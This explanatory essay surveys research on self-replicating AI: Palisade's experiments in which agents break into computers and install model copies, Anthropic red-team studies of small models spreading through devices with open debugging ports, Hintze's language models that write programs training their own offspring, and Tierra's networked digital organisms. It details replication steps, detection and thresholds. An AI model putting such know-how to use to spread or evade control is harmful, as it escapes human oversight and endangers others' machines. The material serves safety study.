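| Qwen3.6-27B | itself | 33% |
| GPT-5.4 | a Qwen model | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 | a Qwen model | about 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | a Qwen model | 81% |

Only the first two rows involve self-replication. When Claude Opus 4.6 succeeds, it installs a Qwen model, so the next break-in depends on Qwen's ability. The 81% therefore measures how well Claude can break in and install a model, which is most of the work of replication, but not the rate at which Claude could spread. The 33% for Qwen3.6-27B is lower but more relevant, because that model produced copies of itself that could repeat the process. It did so on a single A100, a data-centre processor first sold in 2020.

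Palisade also ran a chain in which an agent running on Qwen3.6-27B moved between computers in the United States, Canada, Finland and India, taking about 50 minutes for each hop, according to TokenFeed's *AI agents can now hack, spread and copy themselves fast*. Nobody told the agent which flaws to look for. If each hop had a 33% chance of success, three hops with one attempt at each would all succeed only about once in 27 tries. The chain shows that a replica can make another replica, but it is a poor guide to how often a chain would get that far.

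The conditions favoured the agents. Palisade told them to replicate, so the experiment tested whether they could, not whether they would try without being asked. According to Live in the Future, a secondary account of the study, the scaffold approved every command automatically, a competent administrator would have fixed the flaws, and each target had a processor able to run the model. An agent on the open internet would have to find suitable machines itself and get past defences that Palisade had not installed.

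Claude Opus 4 dates from May 2025, and less than a year later Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 16 times as high. Favorable test conditions can raise both scores, but they don't account for a gap that large.

Scientific American's *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* describes a worm that other researchers built around an undisclosed open-weight model, also in an isolated virtual environment. A defence against one flaw could stop older worms, because they could only follow the instructions their authors had written, but a worm with a language model can look for another flaw.

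### Anthropic's experiments with small models

Palisade's targets had expensive processors, which limits the number of machines such a replicator could use. Zhou and Freeman (2026), two members of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, asked whether a replicator could work without such processors. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, they concluded that small models might be months away from replicating on household devices.

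According to Wallstreetcn's *Claude团队又搞事*, Zhou and Freeman's study divides replication into four steps: finding a target, gaining the ability to run code on it, getting a model to run there, and spreading onward. Earlier benchmarks had covered the first two, so they concentrated on the third. Getting a model to run on a new machine is tricky even for people, because each type of computer needs different software and fails in different ways.

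They ran several separate experiments:

| Question | What happened | What the researchers arranged |
|---|---|---|
| Can a small model set up another on unfamiliar hardware? | Qwen3.5-9B got Llama 3.1 8B running on 8 of 9 types of hardware | The machines to work on |
| Can cheap devices run a capable model together? | Fifteen Android TV boxes, at about $55 each, ran the 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 at 0.39 tokens a second | They divided the model among the boxes themselves |
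| Can an agent spread a model through a network? | GLM-5.2 installed Llama 3.1 8B on all eight simulated devices in 4 of 5 trials, and on seven in the other | Debugging ports with no password, and a separate server for GLM-5.2 |
| Do notes from earlier attempts help? | Qwen3.5-9B's success rate rose from 45% to between 61% and 84% | Software that restarted the agent and passed on its notes |

A token is a word or part of a word, so the TV boxes produced roughly one word every three or four seconds.

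Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could complete many of the individual steps but made mistakes when they had to do them in sequence. The 45% success rate for setting up a model, shown in the last row, may explain why. At that rate, five setups in a row would succeed in about 2% of runs. At 84%, the best rate with notes, they would succeed in about 42%. These estimates assume one attempt at each setup and ignore errors in the other steps.

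Zhou and Freeman let Qwen3.5-9B consult a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, but this made no difference. According to Wallstreetcn, the small model could not identify what to ask when it got into trouble. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* reports that in the network test, no other open-weight model completed the sequence unless GLM-5.2 directed it.

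GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters and takes up more than a terabyte. Holding it would take more than 250 TV boxes, even if each gave the model all 4 GB of its memory. So GLM-5.2 ran elsewhere and installed a model about a hundredth of its size, which could not have continued the spread alone. None of the experiments produced a full self-replicator, because no model could both fit on the devices and spread reliably. Zhou and Freeman acknowledged this: "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator" (quoted in NDTV's *Could AI Infect Your Smart TV?*). They also called the network results an upper bound because of the missing passwords, as Saxton (2026) notes in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*.

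In a smaller experiment at home, Saxton put a one-billion-parameter model on a cheap computer with 4 GB of memory and gave it a list of three devices it was allowed to control. The model tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist. One evening with a very small model proves little, but it illustrates how much less capable the models that fit on a single cheap device are than the ones that pass these tests.

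### File size, speed and detection

Security experts had mixed reactions. In Cyprus Mail's *Anthropic warns of AI models spreading across internet* (2026), Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, saw "vendor exaggeration". Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, worried that a worm might improvise ways into new devices, even though the tests took place under controlled conditions. Townhall's *Anthropic Says AI Models May Soon Replicate Across Household Devices* (2026) quotes Ravid Shwartz Ziv, an AI researcher at Meta, who objected that the network was simulated, its ports were deliberately open, and the capable model ran on separate servers. Zhou and Freeman's own account confirms all three points.

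The more general objections concern size. A model's file is its number of parameters multiplied by the space each one takes, usually between half a byte and two bytes. These are rough times for sending various files over a connection of 100 megabits per second:

| What has to travel | Size | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Text files that define one kind of AI agent | 50 KB | 0.004 seconds |
| Saxton's one-billion-parameter model | 768 MB | 1 minute |
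| A 27-billion-parameter model, compressed to half a byte each | 13.5 GB | 18 minutes |
| The same model at two bytes each | 54 GB | 72 minutes |
| GLM-5.2 | over 1 TB | more than 22 hours |

Tom's Hardware argues that such a worm would be very easy to detect, because it would transfer many gigabytes and the devices sharing a model would exchange traffic constantly. Internet providers could then cut off infected homes, as Zhou and Freeman recommend. NDTV reports their figure that quarantine cleared 92% of infections within 14 days for Mirai, an earlier worm that attacked household devices. Zhou and Freeman also note that a replicator could download weights from a public library of models and would not need to put a model on every machine it captured. That would reduce the traffic between infected machines, though each machine that ran a model would still have to receive it.

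As the first row of the table suggests, an agent could also get around the problem by copying only the text that defines it and leaving the weights where they are. *Personality self-replicators*, a post on the Alignment Forum, points out that this text is about 50 KB for agents such as those built with the OpenClaw framework. But if the agent uses a company's model, the company can cut it off, as Google did with the accounts behind PROMPTFLUX.

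The other practical obstacle is speed. At the speeds measured on the TV boxes, Zhou and Freeman estimate that setting up a model on one new host would take 28 to 51 hours for Qwen3.5-9B and 71 to 150 hours for Gemma 4. A conventional worm can do its work within seconds on a machine it was designed for. A language model would therefore be most useful where ordinary code fails, and Tom's Hardware suggests a hybrid in which conventional code does the routine work.

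The researchers respond to their critics by pointing to how quickly models are improving. Zhou and Freeman projected that models in the 30-billion-parameter class would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their historical rate. This helps answer the objection about size, because such a model would be about 25 times smaller than GLM-5.2, so it would have a far smaller file to send and need much less memory.

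The projection has two weaknesses. It uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which measures general ability, so a model could match GLM-5.2 on the index and still fail at long sequences of system administration. More importantly, GLM-5.2 has only passed a test with the security removed. A small model that equalled it could spread through the many unprotected devices, but the study gives no rate for protected ones. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Cyprus Mail that nobody yet knows how likely such a spread is, and that "it's not zero, but nor is it guaranteed".

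Some experts argue in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* that criminals automating known hacking techniques are a bigger threat than models acting on their own. The experiments fit that view, since every agent in them was following an instruction to spread, and a criminal could give the same instruction.

### Replication in the companies' safety frameworks

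Large AI companies publish frameworks in which they promise stronger safeguards once a model reaches certain levels of ability, called thresholds. Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, included a threshold for replication. Under that policy, a model showed early signs of the ability if its overall success rate on a list of test tasks reached 50%.

Defining an ability by a test score is risky. Under the policy, a model that failed because testers gave it a poor scaffold would be classed as lacking the ability. Pan and colleagues' results made this a practical concern, because their much weaker models completed the whole replication task after evaluations of stronger models had found nothing alarming.

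According to Live in the Future, OpenAI has since reduced replication to a research topic, and Anthropic dropped it from its thresholds in version 3.0 of its policy, about three months before Palisade's study. If that account is right, neither company had a replication threshold that the study's 81% success rate could have crossed.

A framework can still cover part of the ability under another heading, such as hacking, and Anthropic's October study shows that the company is still investigating replication. But unlike research, a threshold commits a company to act when a model passes the test. The case for a threshold has become stronger since 2025, when the best model that UK AISI tested still struggled to set up lasting copies.

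### Exact copies do not evolve

A language model that copies its weight file exactly replicates but does not evolve. The hundredth copy of Qwen3.6-27B has the same weights as the first and is no better at breaking into computers. Networks check data as it arrives and resend whatever is damaged, so the file normally arrives without errors. At the copying error rates Ray used in Tierra, a file of 27 billion weights would arrive with at least 10 million errors.

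Replicas can still behave differently, because language models choose their words partly at random and the computers they run on differ. One replica may find a flaw that another misses. But if replicas pass on only the original weights, scaffold and prompt, selection has no inherited differences to act on, and the successful replica's offspring are no more likely than any others to find the next flaw.

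Selection could act if several models were spreading at once. The Indian Express' *AI could 'self-replicate' and hijack internet, warns Anthropic* quotes Zhou and Freeman's worst case, a swarm of different models on different types of hardware. The models that spread better would become more common, but people would have trained all of them.

Notes are different because a replica can write something that its parent did not have. Qwen3.5-9B's success rate rose over six generations with no change to its weights, and Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI* compares this to Lamarck's theory that organisms pass on what they acquire during their lives. The notes provided heritable variation, but software supplied by the researchers restarted the agent and transferred the notes. The gain came from learning over a line of attempts and did not require competition between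 lines. If replicators carried their own notes from machine to machine, those with more useful notes would spread faster, which would be natural selection acting on text. Heritable changes to the model itself require new weights, which a copying agent does not produce.

| | Palisade's Qwen chain | Anthropic's network test |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the first replicator? | Alibaba trained the model, and Palisade supplied the scaffold and prompt | No complete replicator; people built both models and the scaffold |
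| Who does the copying? | The agent, through the operating system and network | GLM-5.2, which installs a different model |
| Where does variation come from? | Nowhere, as far as the weights are concerned | The same |
| What selects? | Nothing, since the copies are identical | Nothing |
| Who supplies the machine and its rules? | Palisade, including the flaws in the targets | Anthropic, on simulated devices with open ports |

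## Language models that build and train their own offspring

If a model copies its weight file exactly, its descendants are identical and cannot evolve. A model could instead write a program that trains its successor, and later generations might then inherit any mistakes in that program. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) tested whether models that reproduce this way can evolve. He wanted to know whether language models could count as alive under a definition of life that requires Darwinian evolution.

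Other researchers had already made neural networks that copy themselves. *Neural Network Quine* (2018) describes a network that learned to output its own weights, much as a quine prints its own text. In *Self-Replicating Neural Programs* (2021), each program wrote and started two mutated copies of itself. Most of Hintze's models are transformers, the type of network behind Claude and GPT. They are tiny, with about 10,000 to 1.2 million weights, because every generation has to train its models from scratch.

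### A text that trains the next model

Hintze calls the inherited text the genome. It is a Python program, and a model emits it when given the phrase "Let there be life!". An outer program, which he calls the box, carries out each step:

1. The box runs the genome in an empty folder, where the genome writes a training script.
2. The box runs the script on a file containing the genome. The script builds a new model with random weights and trains it to continue the phrase with the genome, one byte at a time.
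3. The box gives the phrase to the trained model and records what it emits.
4. That output is the offspring's genome, and the box runs it in turn.

The genome therefore serves both as a program and as training data, as the description in von Neumann's scheme is both interpreted and copied.

Mutations come from the way language models produce text. The model assigns a probability to every possible next byte, and the box picks one at random according to those probabilities. The chance of an exact copy is the product of the probabilities of all the correct bytes. For a genome of L bytes, this is

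Q = e^(−Lℓ)

where ℓ is the average training loss per byte, a measure of how imperfectly the model has memorized the genome. With 1,791 bytes and a loss of 0.0001, about 84% of copies would be exact.

The simplest ancestor is 1,791 bytes long and trains a model with about 1.2 million weights. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote all the ancestors and the box, and ran the experiments. Hintze prompted Claude, reviewed the code and checked the results.

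Hintze followed this ancestor for three generations and sampled 20 offspring in each. Of the 60 offspring, 43 were exact copies. The rest contained wrong bytes, and all of these mutations were lethal. One changed the name of the output file from "offspring.model" to "ox.tering.model", so the box could not find the trained model. To see whether harmless mutations are inherited, Hintze added 1,027 bytes of comments, which Python ignores. In one offspring, "ever" became "evs." in a comment. All 20 of its offspring had the same change, as did all 20 offspring of one of those.

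The box is also a sandbox, so a genome cannot use the network, start other processes or read another model's folder. This protects the computer and prevents an offspring from copying its parent's weights.

### Which models could write a replicator

Hintze gave 34 other models or model versions a prompt that described the box's rules and asked for a genome. A model succeeded if its genome produced offspring that could also reproduce.

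| Group | Models tried | Models that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Flagship models | 9 | GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini 4 Argon, Laguna S 2.1, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Nemotron 3.5 Super |
| Open-weight models with 14 to 32 billion parameters | 7 | Qwen3.6 27B, Gemma 4 31B |
| Compressed models with up to 30 billion parameters, run locally | 18 | None |

Two of the four flagship models failed for reasons unrelated to ability. One was unavailable, and the provider's filter blocked the request to Claude Opus 5.5, which, working as a coding agent, had already written the ancestors. Grok 4.7 produced plans but no code.

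Each flagship and larger open-weight model had only one conversation, with up to five attempts and an error report after each failure, so a failed conversation is weak evidence that a model cannot do the task. The successes show that models other than Claude can write a working replicator, including a model that anyone can download. However, that replicator trains a far smaller model than the one that wrote it.

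### Selection for accurate copying

To test whether selection could improve a replicator, Hintze started with a poor ancestor, written by Claude, that copied itself exactly only about 5.5% of the time. Its genome included 48 comment lines, called genes, each containing simple arithmetic such as r=r-10. A decoder in the training script added these up to set the model's size, its learning rate (how much each training step changes the weights) and when training stopped. The decoder skipped any line it could not read, so a mutation in a gene adjusted the training instead of breaking the program.

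The population had 100 places. Each model received a budget B of 40 trillion arithmetic operations. Its own training used C of them, and each offspring cost a further R, set at one trillion. The number of offspring was

(B − C) / R, rounded down

The ancestor's training used 15.6 trillion, so it had (40 − 15.6) / 1 = 24.4, rounded to 24 offspring. The box pooled all the offspring, including any that did not work, and drew 100 at random for the next generation. It did not score the models in any other way.

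For three generations, only 7 to 12 of the 100 models were viable. The rate of exact copying then rose to 92% by the 16th generation. Two mutations account for the improvement. Each deleted the line break between two genes, leaving an unreadable line that disabled both. The first mutation made the model slightly wider, and the second raised its learning rate.

| Model | Training cost, in trillions of operations | Offspring | Exact copies among them |
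|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 15.6 | 24 | 2 |
| With the first mutation | 18.5 | 21 | 12 |
| With both mutations | 14.5 | 25 | 21 |

The first mutation made training use more resources and reduced the number of offspring, but it spread because many more of the offspring worked. All 88 viable models in the last generation had inherited both mutations.

This is natural selection by Lewontin's three principles, though in a single population whose ancestor had deliberately bad settings. The genes also encoded settings that mutation could easily adjust. The result shows that selection can tune a self-replicating language model, but tuning is much easier than evolving a new way to copy.

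In an earlier run, Hintze used training speed as a substitute for reproductive success, choosing parents in proportion to how fast they trained, whether or not their offspring worked. A mutant with ruined genes barely trained its model at all, so it finished extremely quickly. In generation 17, it filled 99 of the 100 parent places. None of its offspring could reproduce, and the population died out in generation 18.

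### What adapted and what drifted

Hintze then followed three single lineages for longer. At each step, the box tested several offspring and replaced the parent with the best one, even if that one was worse than the parent. Each genome carried different extra content.

The first carried a shortened version of Ambrose Bierce's story *Moxon's Master* as comments. Selection favoured accurate copying that used little compute, and the compute needed for a copy fell more than 20,000-fold. The model lost its attention layer, the part of a transformer that relates each piece of text to earlier ones, so it was no longer a transformer. It became little more than a lookup table of which byte belongs at which position, which was enough to reproduce the genome. Nothing selected for keeping the story, which lost its title and shrank from 2,141 bytes to 1,282.

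Another genome carried 100 questions and their answers, such as what the capital of France is, and trained its model to answer them. Selection again did not depend on this content. After 300 steps, 26 of the question-and-answer lines had mutated, and the model answered 84 of the 100 questions. No beneficial mutations arose in this lineage.

The remaining lineage had to learn a task in which blocks fall through a world 20 cells wide, and a controller must catch those two cells wide and avoid those four cells wide. The controller has four sensors with a gap in the middle, so a single reading cannot distinguish the two sizes, and it must use a two-bit memory. The controller is a table of 64 letters in the genome, one for each combination of sensor readings and memory. Each letter is one of 12 possible responses, so there are about 10^69 possible tables.

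The box scored each controller on 80 trials. The ancestor, with random letters, got 47.5% right. A controller without memory can get at most 77.5%. The lineage passed 77.5% within 8 steps and reached 100% at step 107, after an hour and a quarter on one graphics card. The controller that reached 100% had evolved to use its memory, since it scored 50% when the memory was fixed at zero.

A model that memorizes its genome well would rarely vary the controller. The ancestor's training script therefore included a mutator, which trained the model on eight versions of the genome with some of the controller's letters changed at random. The model learned to vary about 4 of the 64 letters in each offspring while copying the rest accurately. Hintze expects that adaptation would have been much slower without the mutator.

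An ordinary program that mutated the same table under the same selection improved about as fast. As with the Z80 polynomials, a program does not need to copy itself if the only goal is to solve the task. Selection also ignored the resources needed for copying, which a mutation in the training code doubled at step 2. At step 97, the mutator mutated and could no longer write three of the 12 letters.

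Hintze warns that somebody could select a small replicator for its ability to exploit a security weakness instead of its ability to catch blocks. The cost would not prevent this, but a lack of partial credit might. The block task gave partial credit over 80 trials, and an attempted break-in may give none.

### When the weights are the genome

Training every new model takes a lot of computation, so Hintze also tried the reverse arrangement, in which offspring inherited the model's weights instead of the program. The model still emitted a program, but this one loaded a copy of the model's weights, changed a few at random and saved the result as the offspring. A mistake in emitting the program could ruin one offspring, but later generations would not inherit the mistake unless the weights had changed.

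The ancestor had 10,761 weights, and its program also contained a controller for the block task. A working model's chance of becoming a parent was proportional to 1.2^c, where c was the number of trials it got right, so each extra success raised the chance by 20%. Hintze ran 100 populations of 100 models at each of four mutation rates, for up to 5,000 generations:

| Chance of changing each weight | Average weights changed per copy | Average final score | Highest score any population reached during the run |
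|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.08 | 57% | 65% |
| 3 in 100,000 | 0.32 | 59% | 73% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.11 | 60% | 77% |
| 3 in 1,000,000 | 0.03 | 57% | 68% |

The ancestor scored 50%, so populations improved a little and then stalled. None came near the perfect controller that the text-based lineage had found.

At the highest mutation rate, 75 of the 100 populations died out because harmful changes accumulated faster than selection removed them. The copying code took up 1,430 of the program's 2,030 bytes, so weight changes that altered the program usually altered the copying code.

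Another 12 populations at this rate independently evolved the same change, which switched off their own mutation. The line that changed the weights began with w.add, and in nearly all of their viable models the next two bytes had become #0. Python treats everything after # as a comment, so the line did nothing and the program saved an exact copy of its parent's weights.

A model that does not mutate has an immediate advantage because none of its offspring are broken mutants. If a tenth of a mutating model's offspring fail and none of a non-mutating model's do, the non-mutating model has 11% more working offspring, and its numbers double relative to the other's in less than seven generations. Hintze tried to prevent this by giving a fitness of zero to any offspring identical to its parent. All 80 populations under that rule died out.

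### Copying a real model by teaching

These tiny models learn little beyond their own genomes. A useful language model has more knowledge than it can write into a genome, so Hintze tested whether Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a small Alibaba model with 0.6 billion parameters, could teach an offspring.

Alibaba trained the original on about 36 trillion tokens. A common estimate of training cost is six operations per parameter per token, which gives

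6 × (0.6 × 10^9) × (36 × 10^12) ≈ 1.3 × 10^23 operations

or about eight billion times the cost of training the poor ancestor in the population experiment. Hintze could afford only a small fraction of this.

The model was too small to write a replicator, so Hintze and Claude trained it to emit a 14,258-byte genome. When run, the genome generates text from the parent and trains a new model, which starts with random weights, on that text. The offspring learns to match the parent's probabilities for every possible next token, not just the token the parent generated. It is also trained to emit the genome.

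After 2 billion tokens, the offspring was much better at copying the genome than at reproducing its parent's abilities. Eleven of 16 samples were exact copies of the genome, and two more would have worked. On other tests, it fell well short:

| Test | Parent | Offspring |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions answered, out of 100 | 79 | 28 |
| Attempts at easy Python tasks that succeeded | 81% | 39% |
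| Attempts at medium tasks that succeeded | 64% | 14% |
| Attempts at hard tasks that succeeded | 34% | 0% |

Hintze also used seven standard benchmarks and measured how much of the parent's advantage over guessing the offspring recovered:

recovery = (offspring's score − chance) / (parent's score − chance)

If guessing scores 25%, a parent scores 65% and its offspring scores 39%, the offspring has recovered 14 of the parent's 40 points above guessing, or 35%. The actual average was 36%. This took about two days on a rented H200, a data-centre processor, or three days on an RTX 5090, a graphics card for home computers.

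The experiment did not establish a lasting line of descent. An offspring trained on 800 million tokens produced a genome that trained a grandchild, but that genome specified only 100 million training tokens, and the grandchild could not produce a working genome. A larger training budget might solve this, since offspring trained on a billion or more tokens usually copied the genome correctly, but nobody has shown repeated replication by teaching with a model of this size.

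Training on 2 billion tokens produced a poor copy, and it is also unclear how much better a copy more training could produce. In Hintze's best-fitting curve, benchmark recovery levels off at about 41%, but a straight line with no limit fits as well. His forecast for factual questions is more optimistic, at 76 correct answers after 100 billion tokens, close to the parent's 79.

Further generations would probably lose more. As Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues found in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), models trained on other models' output deteriorate. Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, describes the process with a simple formula. Let q be the share of some body of knowledge that a generation has, σ the share of it that copying preserves, and φ the share that fresh human-written data supplies. If the facts themselves do not change,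 the next generation has

φ + (1 − φ)σq

Without fresh data, φ is zero, and each generation keeps a fraction σ of what the previous one had. If σ is 0.9, about 28% remains after 12 generations. If fresh data supplies 15% each time, the share that remains settles at about 64%. In Le's experiments with a simple word-prediction model trained on Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, 20% of the rare words remained after 12 generations without fresh text. When a tenth of each generation's training text was fresh, 49% remained. Hintze's teaching method supplies no fresh text.

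The other obstacle is the computing power needed for training. Hintze estimates that training 100 offspring on 10 billion tokens each would take about four and a half years on one RTX 5090. That is too slow for a hobbyist to evolve a population, but 100 such cards could train a generation in about 16 days. A large company could afford the cards, although it would have little reason to make worse copies of a model it can copy exactly.

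### Whether such evolution limits itself

Hintze concludes that evolution among self-copying models may limit itself. Most mutations that have any effect are harmful, so selection favours accurate copying. Perfect accuracy is impossible for living things or would take too many resources, but a language model can copy its weights perfectly using almost none. Once it does, it no longer produces the variation that evolution requires.

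Earlier work in Avida supports the first part of this argument. Clune, Misevic and colleagues (2008), in *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation*, found that populations adapted best over the long term with about 4.6 mutations per genome per generation. When the mutation rate could evolve, it ended far below that, even in populations that started above it. The team also ran 50 contests between otherwise identical programs, in which half the programs had the best long-term rate and half did not mutate. In every contest, the programs that did not mutate drove the others extinct within 40 generations.

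The same problem occurs in evolutionary algorithms. In *Effective Mutation Rate Adaptation through Group Elite Selection*, Kumar, Miikkulainen and Liu (2022) call it the vanishing mutation rate problem. To fix it, they judge each mutation rate by the best result it produces in a group of candidates, not by the average. This rule has to be applied by an outside program, which a population evolving only by natural selection doesn't have.

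However, mutation rates do not always collapse. Clune and colleagues found that near-optimal rates evolved when every improvement could be reached by small beneficial steps, but that rates fell too low when a population had to pass through several harmful changes to reach a better design. In the simulated proteins of *Mutation Size Optimizes Speciation in an Evolutionary Model*, selection favoured larger mutations when the environment changed faster or more drastically. In Avida, though, changing which functions earned rewards did not stop mutation rates from falling too low.

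The closest precedent for Hintze's study is *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics* (Shvartzman and Ram, 2024), in which 1,000 neural networks evolved for 6,000 generations. Each network learned to copy the 100-bit string that encoded its design and to recognize handwritten digits. Its accuracy with the digits determined how many offspring it had. The outcome was less final than in Hintze's study because the mutation rate fell 175-fold, to about 0.04 per copy, but not to zero, and beneficial mutations continued to spread.

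Those networks had to divide their training between copying themselves and recognizing digits, so better copying could leave them with fewer offspring. In Hintze's frozen populations, a two-byte change stopped mutation without reducing the number of offspring. This difference may explain the different outcomes, and it suggests that self-limitation depends on how much a replicator must give up to copy itself perfectly.

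Retraining from a text does not necessarily keep mutation going either. Hintze argues that a model which reproduces by sampling cannot avoid errors. But the genome that GPT-6.1 Sol wrote trains its model until each correct byte has a probability above 97.5%, then multiplies the model's outputs by 16 before sampling. This raises the odds of an error at each byte, at most about 0.025 to 1, to the 16th power or less:

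0.025^16 ≈ 2 × 10^−26

A model that reached this training target would in practice never miscopy its genome. GPT-6.1 Sol designed this feature, but a mutation with the same effect would also stop variation.

The successful block-catching lineage does not show how to avoid the problem. It kept mutating for 107 steps, but the box chose each parent by its controller's score and did not compare lines with different mutation rates. A model therefore gained no advantage by mutating less.

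The evidence therefore supports a tendency toward self-limitation, not a law. Only 12 of the 400 populations with weights as their genome froze, all at the highest mutation rate. Most of the populations at lower rates were still mutating after 5,000 generations but had stopped improving. Their main problem was that random changes affected both the controller and the copying code. A better design might separate the two. Self-limitation also gives little protection against a model that people have already made capable, because such a model can spread without evolving.

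### Copying the weights and then fine-tuning them

Hintze suggests an alternative that he did not test. A model would copy its weights exactly, then fine-tune the copy (train it further) on a collection of texts that the model had inherited from its own parent and altered. The offspring would start with all of its parent's knowledge, and fine-tuning would take far less computation than training from scratch. Variation would come from changes to the texts instead of random damage to the weights.

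Some parts of this process exist. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) mentions SEAL, a system in which a model writes training data and then trains on it. The article mainly describes an experiment in which a model with 27 billion weights edited some of them directly. Its best edit raised its score on unseen mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Three smaller versions either made no edit or damaged themselves. A capable model can therefore choose useful changes to its weights, whereas Hintze's random mutations were rarely useful. But every session began with the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate over generations.

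With fine-tuning, selection would still favour any model that skipped a harmful or expensive training step and copied itself exactly. Fine-tuning could also preserve mistakes. Le found that lines of models that inherit their weights retain more when facts stay the same but give more outdated answers when facts change. The method would work best where improvements were frequent and large enough to outweigh the cost and the failures, but nobody has measured whether they would be.

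Hintze calls this possibility Lamarckian self-modification rather than Darwinian evolution, because offspring would inherit what their parents had acquired. The distinction matters less than he suggests, because natural selection could act on inherited texts as it could on notes that replicas carry from machine to machine. Agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine change only the code around a fixed model, whereas a line of models that train their own offspring could also accumulate changes in the model itself.

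### The five questions for Hintze's replicators

| | Text as genome | Weights as genome | Teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the first replicator? | Claude Opus 5.5, under Hintze's direction; seven other models also wrote working genomes | Claude, under Hintze's direction | Alibaba trained the model, and Claude wrote the genome |
| Who does the copying? | The model emits the genome, and the genome's code trains the next model | The program that the model emits copies the weights | The genome's code trains an offspring on its parent's output |
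| Where does variation come from? | Sampling errors and, in one lineage, a built-in mutator | Random changes that the emitted program makes to the weights | Sampling errors, with much of the parent's knowledge lost |
| What selects? | The number of working offspring within a budget, or a score that Hintze chose | Scores on the block task and the ability to reproduce | Nothing, since Hintze did not run a population |
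| Who supplies the machine and its rules? | Hintze and Claude built the box, which runs the programs and samples the models using existing software | The same | Hintze, using existing software and hardware |

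## Whether programs and their computing environment evolve together

Hintze's genomes could change how each model was trained but not the computing environment that ran them. Thomas Ray, who built Tierra, expected more from evolution in a computer. He wrote in *A Computational Approach to Evolutionary Biology* (1995) that life "re-shapes the medium" it lives in and then adapts mostly to other living things.

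The claim that programs and their computing environment evolve together has three versions, which need different evidence:

| Version | What happens | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptation to a fixed machine | Programs come to suit rules that stay the same | The same ancestor evolves differently under different rules |
| Coevolution among programs | Each program is part of the others' environment | A change in one kind of program alters what evolves in another, and the reverse |
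| Changing the machine | Programs alter the machine or its rules, and their descendants adapt to the result | The programs caused the change, it lasted, and later programs evolved differently because of it |

Nearly every experiment so far supports the claim about a fixed machine. Tierra's programs shrank or grew depending on how Ray divided processor time. In a later test on four computers, his ancestor program copied four instructions at a time, and the programs that took over were 512 and then 256 bytes long. When he changed the ancestor to copy one instruction at a time, the common sizes included 346, 90 and 88 bytes. These were single runs, but the difference in sizes fits the change in the copying rule.

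"Machine" here means the rules a program runs under, not the physical parts. In their 1999 conference tutorial, Ray and Hart (*Tierra Tutorial*) note that evolution inside a computer "can not see the hardware". Vacuum tubes and modern chips make no difference to a program if they carry out the same logic. This holds for a single computer, but when Ray connected many computers, their speeds began to matter.

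### The plan for a digital reserve

The original Tierra always reached "permanent evolutionary stasis", as Ray calls it in *Evolution of Complexity*. He hoped that a larger and more varied environment would prevent this. In March 1995, he published *A Proposal to Create a Network-Wide Biodiversity Reserve for Digital Organisms*, a plan to spread Tierra over a very large region of the internet. Volunteers would run the simulator on their own computers, and programs would move between them. In *Provoking a Spontaneous Complexity Increase* (1996), Ray hoped for thousands of participants. Under the proposal's *Commitment* section, the reserve would become permanent if complex software began to evolve.

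Running Tierra on a network gave its programs more memory and processor time, and conditions that kept changing. Tierra used only spare processor time, and in tests from December 1996 it stopped on a computer for 20 minutes whenever somebody touched the keyboard or mouse. A program that could find idle computers would therefore have an advantage.

Ray's team gave each program several simulated processors, which he compared to the cells of an animal. Processors that ran the same part of the code formed a "tissue". By 1997, the hand-written ancestor had two tissues, which worked as follows:

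1. Two reproductive processors each copied half of the program's code for its offspring.
2. Eight sensory processors each fetched a report on a different computer, giving its speed and the number of programs living there.
3. The sensory processors compared the reports in pairs and kept the address of the computer with the most processor time per program.
4. When the copy was finished, the parent sent it to that address.

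For example, a computer that executes 9,000 instructions a second for 300 programs gives each program 30. A slower one that executes 4,000 for 100 programs gives each program 40, so the ancestor would choose the slower one. If another 100 programs moved there too, each would get only 20. The value of a computer therefore depended on its owner's habits and on where other programs went.

### What the programs did with the information

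At first, the programs evolved to lose their sensors. This happened in tests in November and December 1996. The December test used about 140 computers in Japan, the United States and Europe. The programs soon stopped comparing reports and worked through the list of computers in order, which scattered their offspring more or less at random. Later they lost the sensory processor altogether, and in December they chose addresses with a random number generator.

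In the November test, keeping even one sensory processor limited a program to eight processors for copying, because it could have at most 16 in total and the number used for copying normally increased by doubling. But sensing should also have had a large benefit. In December, 37% of the speed readings were zero, which meant that the computer was asleep and any program sent there would die. If random migrants met sleeping computers at that rate, avoiding those computers would have increased the number of surviving migrants by about 60%.

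Part of the explanation was a programming error. Each program was supposed to start reading the list of computers at a random place. A bug made all of them start at the top, so the whole population read only the first 15 or so entries, even when the network had 150 computers. Joseph Hart, Ray's collaborator, found this and a few other faults in early November 1997.

Ray (1998), in *Functional Sensory System*, reports that after the repairs, the sensors lasted indefinitely while other parts of the programs changed. Programs without working sensors had tended to add copying processors up to the limit of 256, but with working sensors, both tissues stayed between 4 and 32 processors. Some genes (working sections of code) were duplicated, with one copy used in each tissue, and the two copies gradually diverged. The programs also evolved many ways of choosing a computer.

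By 2000, Ray had found that the sensory tissue in some programs had split into two tissues, each doing part of the original job, which raised the total from two to three. He had been looking for this kind of increase in complexity, but he called it a first indication, and deciding whether two processors really did different jobs took a lot of human judgement.

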